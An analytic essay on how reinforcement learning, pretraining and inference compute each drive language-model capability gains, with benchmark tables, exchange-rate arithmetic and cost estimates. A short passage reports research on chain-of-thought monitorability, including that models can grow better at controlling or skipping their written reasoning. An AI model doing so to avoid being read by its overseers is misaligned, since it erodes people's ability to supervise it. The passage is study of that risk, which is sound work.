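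Ho and Berg estimated that o1's gain on GPQA Diamond was equivalent to about a 9-fold increase in pretraining compute. Across several pairs of OpenAI and Anthropic models and three benchmarks, their estimates ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central value of about 10-fold. They thought the reasoning models had most likely used less than 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts. At least on maths and science tests, a small increase in training compute therefore improved results about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, provided the models also used more inference compute to produce longer answers.

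The method probably underestimates the gain because, as Ho and Berg note, later GPT models had better training methods as well as more compute, and the fitted curve attributes all of the improvement to compute. If a tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 10 points but the curve shows 20, a reasoning model that is 20 points better will appear equivalent to one tenfold increase instead of two.

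Kaplan's index scores provide a rough check on Epoch AI's estimate. GPT-4.5's score implies a gain of roughly 10 points per tenfold increase in pretraining compute. At that rate, o1's 15.5-point lead over GPT-4o is equivalent to about 1.5 tenfold increases, or a factor of 35, which is within Epoch AI's range but above its central estimate.

Ho and Berg also tried to divide the gain between training and longer thinking. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain with extended thinking switched off to its gain with it on. The two parts were roughly equal on a logarithmic scale, which for a total gain of 10 means a factor of about 3 from each. On Ord's three benchmarks, longer reasoning accounted for between 63% and 92% of the gain.

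Most of this disagreement comes from how Epoch AI and Ord treated the model's visible answers. With extended thinking off, 3.7 Sonnet still wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, because it reasoned in the answer itself. On Ord's line for MATH level 5, that much extra text is worth 6 to 9 points. With the 6 points of direct gain, the model without extended thinking would score 12 to 15 points above its predecessor, which is 35% to 45% of the whole improvement. Epoch AI's method counts all of that as training, while Ord's counts only the 6 points. Ord's method better measures what RL adds at a given inference cost, because a token costs the same wherever the model writes it.

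### Models with the same pretraining loss

Kaplan held base model quality fixed. The scores below are on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as 机器之心 reports them.

| Step | Pretraining loss | Index score | Gain | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 | 0.904 to 0.904 | 127 to 142.5 | 15.5 | Reasoning RL, longer chains |
| o1 to o3 | 0.904 to 0.902 | 142.5 to 149 | 6.5 | Ten times the training compute, longer chains |
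| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | 0.904 to 0.876 | 127 to 137 | 10 | Larger pretraining run |
| Claude 3.5 to 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 to 0.279 | 130 to 132.9 | 2.9 | Later training, no reasoning mode |
| Claude 3.6 to 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 to 0.279 | 132.9 to 140.5 | 7.6 | Reasoning RL, longer chains |

Losses are comparable only within one company. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better base than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Kaplan objects to using loss as a speed limit for the industry because, as 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) explains, such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that a model's loss sets a minimum for its capabilities but not a maximum.

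Equal loss rules out a better base model as the source of these gains, but they could come from anything done after pretraining. Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored 2.9 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet without a reasoning mode, so ordinary post-training improvements account for some of the total. Extra reasoning tokens account for much more. The index combines ordinary benchmark scores, and o1 and o3 earned theirs with long chains of thought that GPT-4o did not write. If Ord's split for Claude 3.7 Sonnet also held for o1, RL would bring between 1 and 6 of the 15.5 points at GPT-4o's token count.

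In the table, the step from o1 to o3 comes closest to measuring the effect of a tenfold increase in RL compute. Its 6.5-point gain is an upper estimate for RL alone, because o3 also reasoned for longer. That figure is also uncertain, since Epoch AI's public index lists o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, a gain of 4.4 points. The 90% intervals are 140.9 to 143.7 for o1 and 145.3 to 148.5 for o3, so the gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 7 points.

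### Half of the gains in open models

Ivanov's regression, which put about half of the progress of open-weight models outside log-perplexity, extends the equal-loss comparison to 19 models. The fitted formula is

index score = *a* + *b* × log-perplexity of the base model + *c* × release date,

with the log-perplexities corrected for differences in tokenizers. The coefficient *c* is the yearly gain at a fixed quality of base model, 6.9 points with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. That is 52% of the yearly progress of the best open-weight models, and the interval on the share runs from 35% to 75%.

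The fit is good for such a simple formula, explaining 90% of the variation among models ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Small changes in method barely affected the estimate. Restricting the sample to a single laboratory changed it more, though it stayed within the error bars. Mowshowitz, without such data, judged that perplexity misses at least half of the picture, which is about what Ivanov found.

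RL is only one contributor to the 52%. Longer reasoning, better worked examples and better use of tokens all raise the index without changing the base model's perplexity. Some of the gain may even come from pretraining. As Epoch AI's Ho and Berg note, DeepSeek partly trained its V3 model on the output of an early reasoning model. Such text could make a base model much better at reasoning while barely changing how well it predicts web pages or code, and the regression would attribute the improvement to the passage of time.

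All 19 models were reasoning models, so the figure also leaves out the jump that came with the first reasoning models. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Models that make better use of their tokens

Ivanov's result covers models from many developers. Within OpenAI's series, the relationship between loss and capability is more puzzling. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times as fast in early 2026, but the company's capability scores did not speed up to match. METR sees no change in trend at that point in either Epoch AI's index or its own. If a better base model makes a better final model, the scores should have started rising faster too.

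Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation on 5 December 2026 for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). In their view, a model's score depends on the quality of its base model and on how efficiently it uses additional output tokens. Better use of tokens can raise benchmark scores while the base model hardly changes, and the balance between the two has shifted over the years at OpenAI. The capability indices reflect both because they let a model use as many tokens as suits it.

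A hypothetical example shows how this could hide the bend. Suppose a developer gained 15 index points in 2025, 13 from better use of tokens and 2 from a better base. In 2026 it gained another 15, but 5 came from better use of tokens and 10 from a better base. The loss curve would bend sharply downwards between the two years, while the index would rise in a straight line.

The explanation fits the rest of the evidence quite well. The loss of OpenAI's models stayed nearly flat from GPT-4o to o3 while their scores rose by 22 points, and Ord, comparing the two Claude models, attributes most of that kind of rise to longer reasoning. Kaplan also cites an OpenAI finding that models can do more tasks without any chain of thought as loss falls, which a better base model should make possible. RL contributes mostly by increasing token use, since it is the stage that teaches a model to reason at length.

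METR presents all this as a possibility. It does so in a research note, a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports and that does not necessarily represent its view. There are also simpler explanations. METR estimates that the decline in OpenAI's loss sped up by a factor of four to ten, depending on how it fits the trend, and if Ord is right that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, the discrepancy to explain is smaller. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the earlier years when OpenAI's was flat.

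It would be easy to test this hypothesis with an index computed using a small, fixed allowance of tokens, which would exclude most of the progress in using long chains of thought. If METR's researchers are right, this index should bend in early 2026 along with OpenAI's loss and show little of the acceleration that came with o1.

### When each laboratory sped up

Another way to estimate RL's contribution is to look at progress since developers began to scale it. Epoch AI reports that since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Taken at face value, these rates imply that 8 of the 14 points, or 57%, came from the switch to reasoning.

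Using the trend for non-reasoning models as the baseline probably overstates RL's share of the progress, because developers moved their best researchers and much of their compute to reasoning models. If they had kept working as hard on non-reasoning models, those might well have improved by more than 6 points a year.

The date when progress sped up is also uncertain. A second analysis from Epoch AI, which compares periods instead of kinds of model, finds that scores rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The first reasoning model came out five months after April, so reasoning RL can't have caused the change if it began then. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40%, with a break in October 2024, which fits RL as the cause much better. Statistical fits often place a break a few months off when data points are sparse, so the April date is weak evidence against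 RL.

A later Epoch AI study of four measures found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as others. Two separate straight lines best fit the three measures that sped up, with a one-off jump between them and a steeper slope for reasoning models. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, shows no acceleration. On WeirdML, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their RL at work under such tight limits. METR's account of token use would predict the same result, because restricting what a model can try gives it less room to benefit from long reasoning. However, WeirdML results go back only about a year before the first reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

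The measures that sped up consist largely of maths and programming, where software can check an answer and RL is easiest to apply. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in METR's November 2026 update of its time-horizon chart. The length of the tasks that models can complete had been doubling every four months, and gains on checkable work remained exponential. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. This pattern is what one would expect if RL drove the speed-up, but longer reasoning would produce much the same pattern, because extra tokens also help most when a model can check its own work.

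*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2026), a running page of notes on the forum LessWrong, breaks the trend down by company and argues that only OpenAI accelerated in 2024. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast and soon set the frontier, so the industry's trend became almost identical to OpenAI's. Anthropic's scores show no such change in 2024, but they sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Because Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either sped up, it then caught up and took the lead.

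nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's later break may simply be the gain from large-scale reasoning RL, arriving a year after OpenAI's. Each company sped up once, by about a factor of two. Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, well before its break, so on this reading the scale of the RL mattered more than the decision to use it. Many people instead credit coding agents that speed up Anthropic's research, and a heavily redacted METR study of November 2026 found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at the company. But nobody offered that explanation for OpenAI's break in 2024, when agents weren't yet good enough to help much.

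A larger base model may also explain some of Anthropic's recent gains. By the company's own fit, its index scores rose 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point above that line, and Claude Mythos Preview, from a larger family of models, scored 5.8 points above it. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart of the scores and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, matches the data quite well. A larger base model would produce such a jump with no change in RL. Anthropic's pretraining loss also fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.250 for Mythos Preview, after three Sonnet models in a row with no improvement.

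### Ord's forecast, a year later

In late 2025 Ord forecast that RL could scale up only one or two more tenfold increases before further gains required much more total training compute. RL initially used little compute compared with pretraining. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a developer can increase it 100-fold and only roughly double the total. After that, each further tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total several-fold, and by Ord's estimates it improves capability less than a tenfold increase in pretraining or inference compute would.

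The best models at the time scored a little over 150. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro 154 in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 152 in December. These are the scores of Anthropic's 2026 models on its own version of the index, again from 机器之心:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (August) | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | 0.243 | 177.4 |
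| Claude Fable 5.2 (strongest released) | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4 on the same index, 27 points above o3. That is a gain of about 17 points a year, slightly faster than the frontier had been moving since September 2024. Progress has therefore not slowed, and anyone who took Ord's forecast to mean that it would by late 2026 was wrong. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so the comparison somewhat favours Claude.

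Work after pretraining also seems to have kept improving the models. Fable 5.1 scores 4.7 points above Fable 5 with almost the same loss. Fable 5.2 scores 3.6 points above the unreleased August model, which has nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2 and may be an earlier version of it. Each gain is comparable to the whole step from o1 to o3, and Anthropic made both within a few months. The figures don't show how much extra RL compute the gains took, and better tasks or longer reasoning could have produced them without any.

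Yearly totals also don't settle how much each tenfold increase in RL compute adds, because too many other things improved in the same year. OpenAI's loss fell from roughly its 2024 level to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and to 0.732 for an unreleased model. If gw is right, that drop delivered two years of pretraining research at once. Suppose a developer gains 17 index points in a year in which it also multiplies its RL compute by ten. If better pretraining added 10 points and longer reasoning added 4, the extra RL compute added 3, and Ord's slope would look about right. If they added 4 and 3, the extra RL compute added 10, and Ord's slope would look far too low.

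Kaplan has said that most 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If that figure covers both stages, and pretraining took 10²⁵ operations, then RL took less than nine times as much, so Anthropic cannot have scaled RL for these models many tenfolds past the point where it becomes expensive. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run, because better methods account for so much of the progress. If so, Ord could be right that RL becomes expensive to scale, but his forecast could still be a poor guide to the pace of progress, because it concerns the return to compute and largely leaves out improvements in how developers use it.

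The boundary between pretraining and RL may also become harder to draw. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards smaller base models with very heavy RL, and that some might move ordinary next-token training into the RL stage. Gains at equal pretraining loss would then include much of what pretraining now contributes, and counts of RL compute would include the compute used for it.

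## How much of one kind of compute replaces another?

Ord's forecast that RL would become a poor use of compute depends on how much RL a developer needs to match a given increase in pretraining. No laboratory has published that comparison for a large model. Ord estimated it by combining two exchange rates, one between pretraining and inference and one between inference and RL.

Suppose that a benchmark score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of each kind of compute, and that the gains simply add:

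score = *a* + *s*(P) × log₁₀ *P* + *s*(I) × log₁₀ *I* + *s*(R) × log₁₀ *R*,

where *P*, *I* and *R* are the compute for pretraining, inference and RL, and each *s* is a slope. One tenfold of pretraining adds *s*(P) to the score. Getting the same gain from inference takes *q* = *s*(P) / *s*(I) tenfolds, and one tenfold of inference is worth *r* = *s*(I) / *s*(R) tenfolds of RL. One tenfold of pretraining is therefore worth

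*q* × *r* = *s*(P) / *s*(R)

tenfolds of RL. Ord's *r* is 2, from the half-slope rule on OpenAI's AIME charts. His *q* is 1.5, and it comes from older work.

### From pretraining to inference

Jones (2021) measured such a trade in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with stones. The players were versions of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Such an agent gets stronger if its network trains for longer or if it searches more positions before each move. Jones trained about 200 agents and found that ten times the training compute made up for about 15 times less compute at test time. Since log₁₀ 15 is 1.18, *q* is about 1.2. The trade stopped when the search had shrunk to a single position.

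Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI collected trades of this sort in 2023 from five methods, including tree search, repeated sampling and chains of thought. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb, that each method can save about one tenfold of compute. The price is somewhat more than one tenfold of the other kind. Villalobos and Atkinson stressed that the numbers vary too much between methods and tasks for a precise general rate, and their own examples bear this out:

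| Method | The trade | *q* |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on far more text | 2 tenfolds more training save 1 of inference | 0.5 |
| Tree search in Hex (Jones) | 1 tenfold more training saves 1.18 of inference | 1.2 |
| Repeated sampling with AlphaCode, a 2022 programming system | 1.5 tenfolds more inference save 1 of training | 1.5 |
| Repeated sampling where checking an answer is cheap | 6 tenfolds more inference save 3 of training | 2 |

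Ord writes that Jones, and Villalobos and Atkinson, both estimate that matching a 100-fold increase in training takes a roughly 1,000-fold increase in inference. But Jones's rate gives 15 × 15, or 225-fold. The figure is fair for Villalobos and Atkinson if AlphaCode is typical. In an earlier essay for Forethought, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord wrote that ten times the inference is often worth between half an order of magnitude and a full order of magnitude of pretraining. That puts *q* between 1 and 2, with a midpoint of 1.5.

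None of this evidence comes from reasoning models. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) provides evidence that does, by grouping recent language models by training compute and comparing how many tokens they needed to reach the same score. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOPs needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla reports this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, which is almost exactly Jones's figure. On a test of reasoning over long documents, the gap between two neighbouring groups was about a factor of ten.

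The close agreement between Hex and graduate-level science is probably a coincidence. The models in different groups come from different developers and dates, and models with more training compute tend to be newer, so better methods probably explain part of the 14-fold gap. The true *q* on GPQA could easily be below 1.

### A million times more reinforcement learning

By the usual convention, each GPT generation uses 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last, which is two tenfold increases. With *q* at 1.5, matching the resulting gain takes three tenfold increases in inference compute. With *r* at 2, matching those three takes six tenfold increases in RL compute, so Ord concluded that a gain the size of a GPT generation would need about a million times more RL compute.

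Both rates sit in the exponent, so modest changes in either have an enormous effect:

| *q* | *r* | Tenfolds of RL per tenfold of pretraining | RL needed to match 100 times the pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 1,000,000 times |
| 1.18 | 2 | 2.4 | 50,000 times |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1,000 times |
| 1.18 | 1 | 1.2 | 225 times |

Using Jones's own figure instead of Ord's reading of Jones cuts the estimate by a factor of 20. Setting *r* to 1, which treats RL as equal to inference, would fit the token counts for o3 and GPT-5 if OpenAI had only tripled its RL compute between them. Using the top of Ord's earlier range (*q* = 2) with *r* = 2 raises the estimate to 100 million.

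Pretraining and RL can also be compared without going through inference, because OpenAI's published AIME scores allow a rough estimate of all three slopes. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the log-odds of solving an AIME problem rose by 1.73. On the o1 charts, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.39 for inference and 0.69 for RL. If GPT-4.5 took ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4o, one tenfold of pretraining is worth 1.2 tenfolds of inference (*q*) and 2.5 of RL. Matching a GPT generation, which is 100 times the pretraining compute, would then take 100,000 times the RL compute. But OpenAI never disclosed the pretraining ratio between the two models. If it was 30, the RL multiple falls to about 2,500, and if it was 5, the multiple rises to 15 million.

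AIME also overstates the gains from pretraining, since GPT-4.5 improved far more there than on science or software. The capability index covers a wider range of tasks. On Anthropic's version, GPT-4.5 gained 10 points over GPT-4o, and o3, with ten times the RL compute of o1, gained 6.5 over o1. The ratio is 1.5, which makes a GPT generation equivalent to about 1,200 times more RL compute. Epoch AI's public index puts the gain from o1 to o3 at 4.4 points, and using that figure instead gives 35,000 times. Both estimates are probably too low, because o3's gain includes the effect of its longer reasoning. The best budget splits in the chess experiments implied a ratio of 2.6 to 4, or at least 160,000 times more RL compute, though performance rises more steeply with pretraining in chess than in text.

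A millionfold increase in RL compute for one generation's worth of progress is therefore possible but looks high. A range from a few thousand to a few hundred thousand fits the evidence on language models better, and even the bottom of that range is a very large increase.

### Whether the rates multiply

Ord's *q* is the number of tenfolds of inference worth one tenfold of pretraining, and his *r* is the number of tenfolds of RL worth one tenfold of inference. Their product converts pretraining to RL only if both rates use the same inference slope, so that it cancels. But *q* comes from tree search and repeated sampling, while *r* comes from o1's chain of thought. Suppose that ten times the samples add 17 points to a score, ten times the chain of thought adds 30, and ten times the RL adds 15. If *q* measured against sampling is 1.5, a tenfold of pretraining adds 25.5 points, which is worth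 25.5 / 15, or 1.7, tenfolds of RL. Multiplying 1.5 by an *r* of 2 (30 / 15) gives 3 instead. For a whole GPT generation, a hundredfold increase in pretraining, the equivalent increase in RL is about 2,500 times, but the product gives a million.

A better method of using inference compute generally lowers *q* and raises *r*, so multiplying *q* from an old method by *r* from a new one overstates the product.

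Another problem with using Jones's experiment as evidence about pretraining is that all of AlphaZero's training is RL, since it learns by playing against itself with no human games to imitate. Taken literally, the Hex result means that one tenfold of inference is worth 0.85 tenfolds of RL. Ord's *r* for language models is more than twice that. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Jones's agents started from nothing and included networks of different sizes, whereas o1 kept the same base model throughout its RL. Using training compute for a larger network serves part of the purpose that pretraining serves for a language model.

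Jones counted compute and Ruiloba Portilla counted tokens, so their figures aren't directly comparable. A model pretrained with ten times the compute is usually larger, by a factor of about 3.2 if its developer follows the 2022 scaling law, and each of its tokens then takes about 3.2 times as much compute to produce. The 14-fold reduction in tokens on GPQA would therefore be only a 4.5-fold reduction in compute, which makes *q* about 0.7. Tokens are the better unit for Ord's purpose, since *r* compares longer chains with more RL on a model of fixed size, but then Jones's figure needs converting too. If the networks in Hex grew in the same proportion, ten times the training compute would cut the number of positions searched about 47-fold, and *q* would be 1.7. The correction that lowered Ord's figure from a million to 50,000 could then disappear, depending on how fast the networks grew.

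Finally, the formula assumes that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same gain across the whole range. The o1 and o3 charts cover four orders of magnitude of RL compute, and the curves that Khatri and colleagues fitted flatten within about two orders of magnitude of their midpoint. No one has published a curve that covers six.

### Why one kind runs out

The evidence on language models is mostly against a fixed exchange rate, under which enough of one kind of compute could always make up for a lack of another. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every period, and that models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. Curves of equal score, plotted against training and inference compute, were roughly L-shaped, whereas a fixed exchange rate would give straight lines on logarithmic axes. On an L-shaped curve, one kind of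 compute can replace the other only near the corner. Along either arm, adding more of one kind achieves almost nothing without more of the other.

In an invented example, a model solves a problem only if it knows the right method and carries it out without a mistake. It knows the method for 50% of the problems and carries it out correctly 40% of the time, so it scores 20%. Spending more inference compute on checking raises the rate of correct execution to 80% and the score to 40%. Spending more compute on pretraining instead raises the share of problems whose method it knows to 80% and the score to 32%. Doing both raises the score to 64%, a gain of 44 points, which is more than the separate gains of 20 and 12 points combined. The original model can't score above 50% however long it reasons, because it knows the method for only half the problems.

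OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a cleaner comparison, because they came out on the same day and the larger one took nine times the training compute. The larger model scored higher at every reasoning setting. On SciCode, a hard scientific programming test, it also gained 5.15 times as much score per extra token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests customer service agents, the smaller model gained more per token. Ruiloba Portilla attributes this to the smaller model benefiting most on problems within its reach. These gains are measured per token rather than per tenfold increase in tokens, so a model that uses fewer tokens automatically shows a larger gain, and the factor of five exaggerates the difference. The pattern across benchmarks still roughly matches the invented example, with pretraining and inference compute substituting for each other on easier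 tasks and depending on each other on harder ones.

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* puts pretraining and repeated sampling in a single formula, fitted to 106 small models of 5 million to 901 million parameters:

loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β + *G* / *k*^γ.

Here the loss is the average negative logarithm of the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right, *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens. The first three terms have the form of the 2022 scaling law, and the last is a penalty for making too few attempts.

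Each penalty shrinks only when its own input grows, so the exchange rate depends on which penalty is larger. Suppose that tenfold more of either kind of compute removes 29% of its penalty. If the penalty for too little pretraining is 0.40 and the penalty for too few attempts is 0.10, tenfold more pretraining lowers the loss by 0.116. No number of attempts can match that, because removing their entire penalty would lower the loss by only 0.10, so *q* is infinite. If the penalties are reversed, tenfold more pretraining lowers the loss by 0.029, and 1.7 times as many attempts would do the same, so *q* is 0.2.

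Model size complicates the trade because it enters both budgets, so a smaller model can read more text and make more attempts for the same money. The researchers compared models that had used equal training compute and equal inference compute. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the figures work out as follows:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Attempts | Solved in at least one attempt |
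|---|---|---|---|
| 455 million (best of the models sized by the 2022 law) | 9 billion | 2 | 27.3% |
| 37 million (best of the overtrained models) | 115 billion | 27 | 49.9% |

The small, heavily trained model won on all eight tasks. Its advantage survived fine-tuning on the three tasks tested, though fine-tuning reduced the amount of extra text that was worth using. Both models scored close to zero on some tasks (0.14% against 0.07% on one set of school science questions), and the scoring assumes a perfect checker. Even so, the experiment shows that two developers with identical totals for pretraining and inference can end up 23 points apart, so the exchange rate between the totals depends on the size of the model.

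Shen and colleagues did not find the same shift in chess. When they optimised pretraining together with RL, the best amount of pretraining text stayed close to what the 2022 law recommends. They scored models on one attempt, so a small model gained nothing from needing less compute per attempt.

In their joint law, more pretraining text steepens the RL curve, so more RL must also increase the gain from pretraining. Each tenfold increase in RL raises the gain from ten times the pretraining tokens by 1.6 to 1.9 points. A formula in which the gains add, like the one behind *q* × *r*, has no term for this interaction.

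Shen and colleagues examined individual moves to explain this dependence. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves the model already favoured. A better-pretrained model therefore gives RL more correct moves to strengthen and fewer wrong ones. RL also made the models consider more alternatives, but they didn't look further ahead and still struggled with lines of more than five moves.

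### Pretraining and unwritten reasoning

Pretraining can quite directly replace some of the inference compute that models use to write a chain of thought. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models perform without writing a chain and how far they can control what their chain contains, because both make it harder for people to supervise a model by reading its reasoning. Lower perplexity in the base model and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain. RL and training on model-generated data could increase control over the chain.

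draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence and reports a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without a chain. Models with lower perplexity are mostly newer and have had better training at every stage, so the correlation alone wouldn't establish the cause. Epoch AI, writing before OpenAI published its study, had noticed that the reasoning models can do in a single pass through their layers seemed to be growing exponentially, and that RL did not seem to be driving it. It suspected that the growth might require larger models.

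Pretraining increases the work a model does per token, so the model needs fewer tokens. A model that manages three dependent steps per token solves a 300-step problem in 100 tokens, while a model that manages one needs 300. If only the number of steps mattered, tripling the steps per token would be a perfect substitute for tripling the tokens. However, pretraining can reduce the number of tokens only so far, much as in Hex, because only so many dependent steps fit into one pass through the layers.

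Epoch AI observes that harder tasks often need more steps by their nature, and that scaling RL does not particularly increase the number of steps a model completes in each forward pass. Equating a 100-fold increase in RL compute with a 10-fold increase in inference compute implies that they are alternatives, but most of the gain from RL, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, appears only if inference compute grows too.

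Architecture could make the token-based rates even less reliable. According to draganover, GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes each token through the same layers several times before writing the next one. Such a model uses more inference compute per token but needs fewer tokens. A comparison that counted only tokens, as on GPQA, would then overstate how much inference compute pretraining replaces, because it would leave out the extra compute per token.

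## What does each further tenfold cost?

An exchange rate counts tenfold increases in compute, but the price of a tenfold increase depends on where the developer starts. It costs an extra $9 million for a developer now spending $1 million and an extra $9 billion for one spending $1 billion. How often the developer has to pay matters too. Training is a one-off cost, while inference costs money every time somebody uses the model:

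total cost = training cost + uses × tokens per use × cost per token.

Suppose training costs $100 million and a typical answer costs one cent to generate. Training adds ten cents to each answer if the model gives a billion answers, and a tenth of a cent if it gives 100 billion. If the model needs 30 times as many tokens to reach its best scores, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on MATH level 5, each answer costs 30 cents to generate, however many there are. Ord emphasises that more users reduce the training cost per answer but not the cost of generating a long one.

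A bigger pretraining run usually produces a larger model, which costs more per token for as long as it is used. RL doesn't change the number of parameters, but it often makes answers longer, which also makes each answer cost more.

### Why the first tenfolds of RL were cheap

If pretraining takes 100 units of compute and RL starts at one unit, the totals are as follows:

| Pretraining | RL | Total | Growth in the total for the last tenfold of RL |
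|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 100 | 10 | 110 | 1.09 times |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2 times |

The first row is close to Ord's guess for the first reasoning models, whose training he thinks cost about 1.01 times as much as training the base model alone. The second row is his illustration of the step from o1 to o3. A tenfold increase in RL that adds 9% to the total training cost is worthwhile for almost any capability gain. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5.

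In November 2025, Ord estimated that developers had already multiplied RL compute by about a million while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about half a million, which Ord rounds to a million. xAI's Grok 4 trained on 200,000 chips. Ord estimates that a run a million times larger would need a million new data centres of that size and five years of the world's electricity. A gain the size of a GPT generation may take only a few thousand times more RL compute, but that would still multiply the total cost by more than a thousand.

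### Where the laboratories stand

Developers rarely disclose how much compute they spend on RL. OpenAI gave no absolute figure for o1 or for o3, which used ten times as much as o1. In 2025 Epoch AI used DeepSeek-R1 as a stand-in for o1 because the two had similar scores. It estimated that R1's reasoning training used 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million, 20% of the cost of pretraining the base model.

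That share is probably too high, because Epoch AI's figure rests on an estimate that the model wrote about 2 trillion tokens during RL. R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes, at a generous 10,000 tokens each, come to only 53 billion, so R1's other RL stages would have to be enormous to make up the difference. Khatri and colleagues' figure for R1-Zero was 3.75%. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra spent under 1% of its pretraining compute on RL, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning under 0.01%, but both had first been trained to imitate reasoning written by other models, which reduces the work left for RL.

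Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were rushing to spend hundreds of millions and then billions. According to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, a typical reasoning stage took 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, while the largest training runs of the time, such as the one for Grok 3, took more than 10²⁶. RL compute could therefore grow by two or three tenfolds before matching those runs. Epoch AI calculated that, at one tenfold every three to five months, this would take about a year, after which RL compute would grow only as fast as training compute as a whole, about fourfold a year.

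xAI may have got there sooner. A chart in its launch video for Grok 4, in July 2025, drew the bar for RL about as tall as the bar for pretraining. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't quite reached that level by November 2025 but probably weren't far off.

The broadest estimate for 2026 is the research firm SemiAnalysis's breakdown of the combined compute of Anthropic and OpenAI, reproduced in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026). Pretraining's share falls from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share of RL and other later training rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are projections. At the late-2026 shares, a further tenfold increase in RL and other later training would multiply the two companies' training compute by about nine.

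These shares cover everything the companies do, including experiments, abandoned runs and several models at once, which is very different from the compute behind one model. Epoch AI found that final training runs took a minority of research compute at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending before going public. One base model can also be the starting point for many RL runs. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o. If pretraining a base model takes 100 units of compute and each of three RL runs on it takes 50, RL takes more compute than pretraining overall but half as much for any one model.

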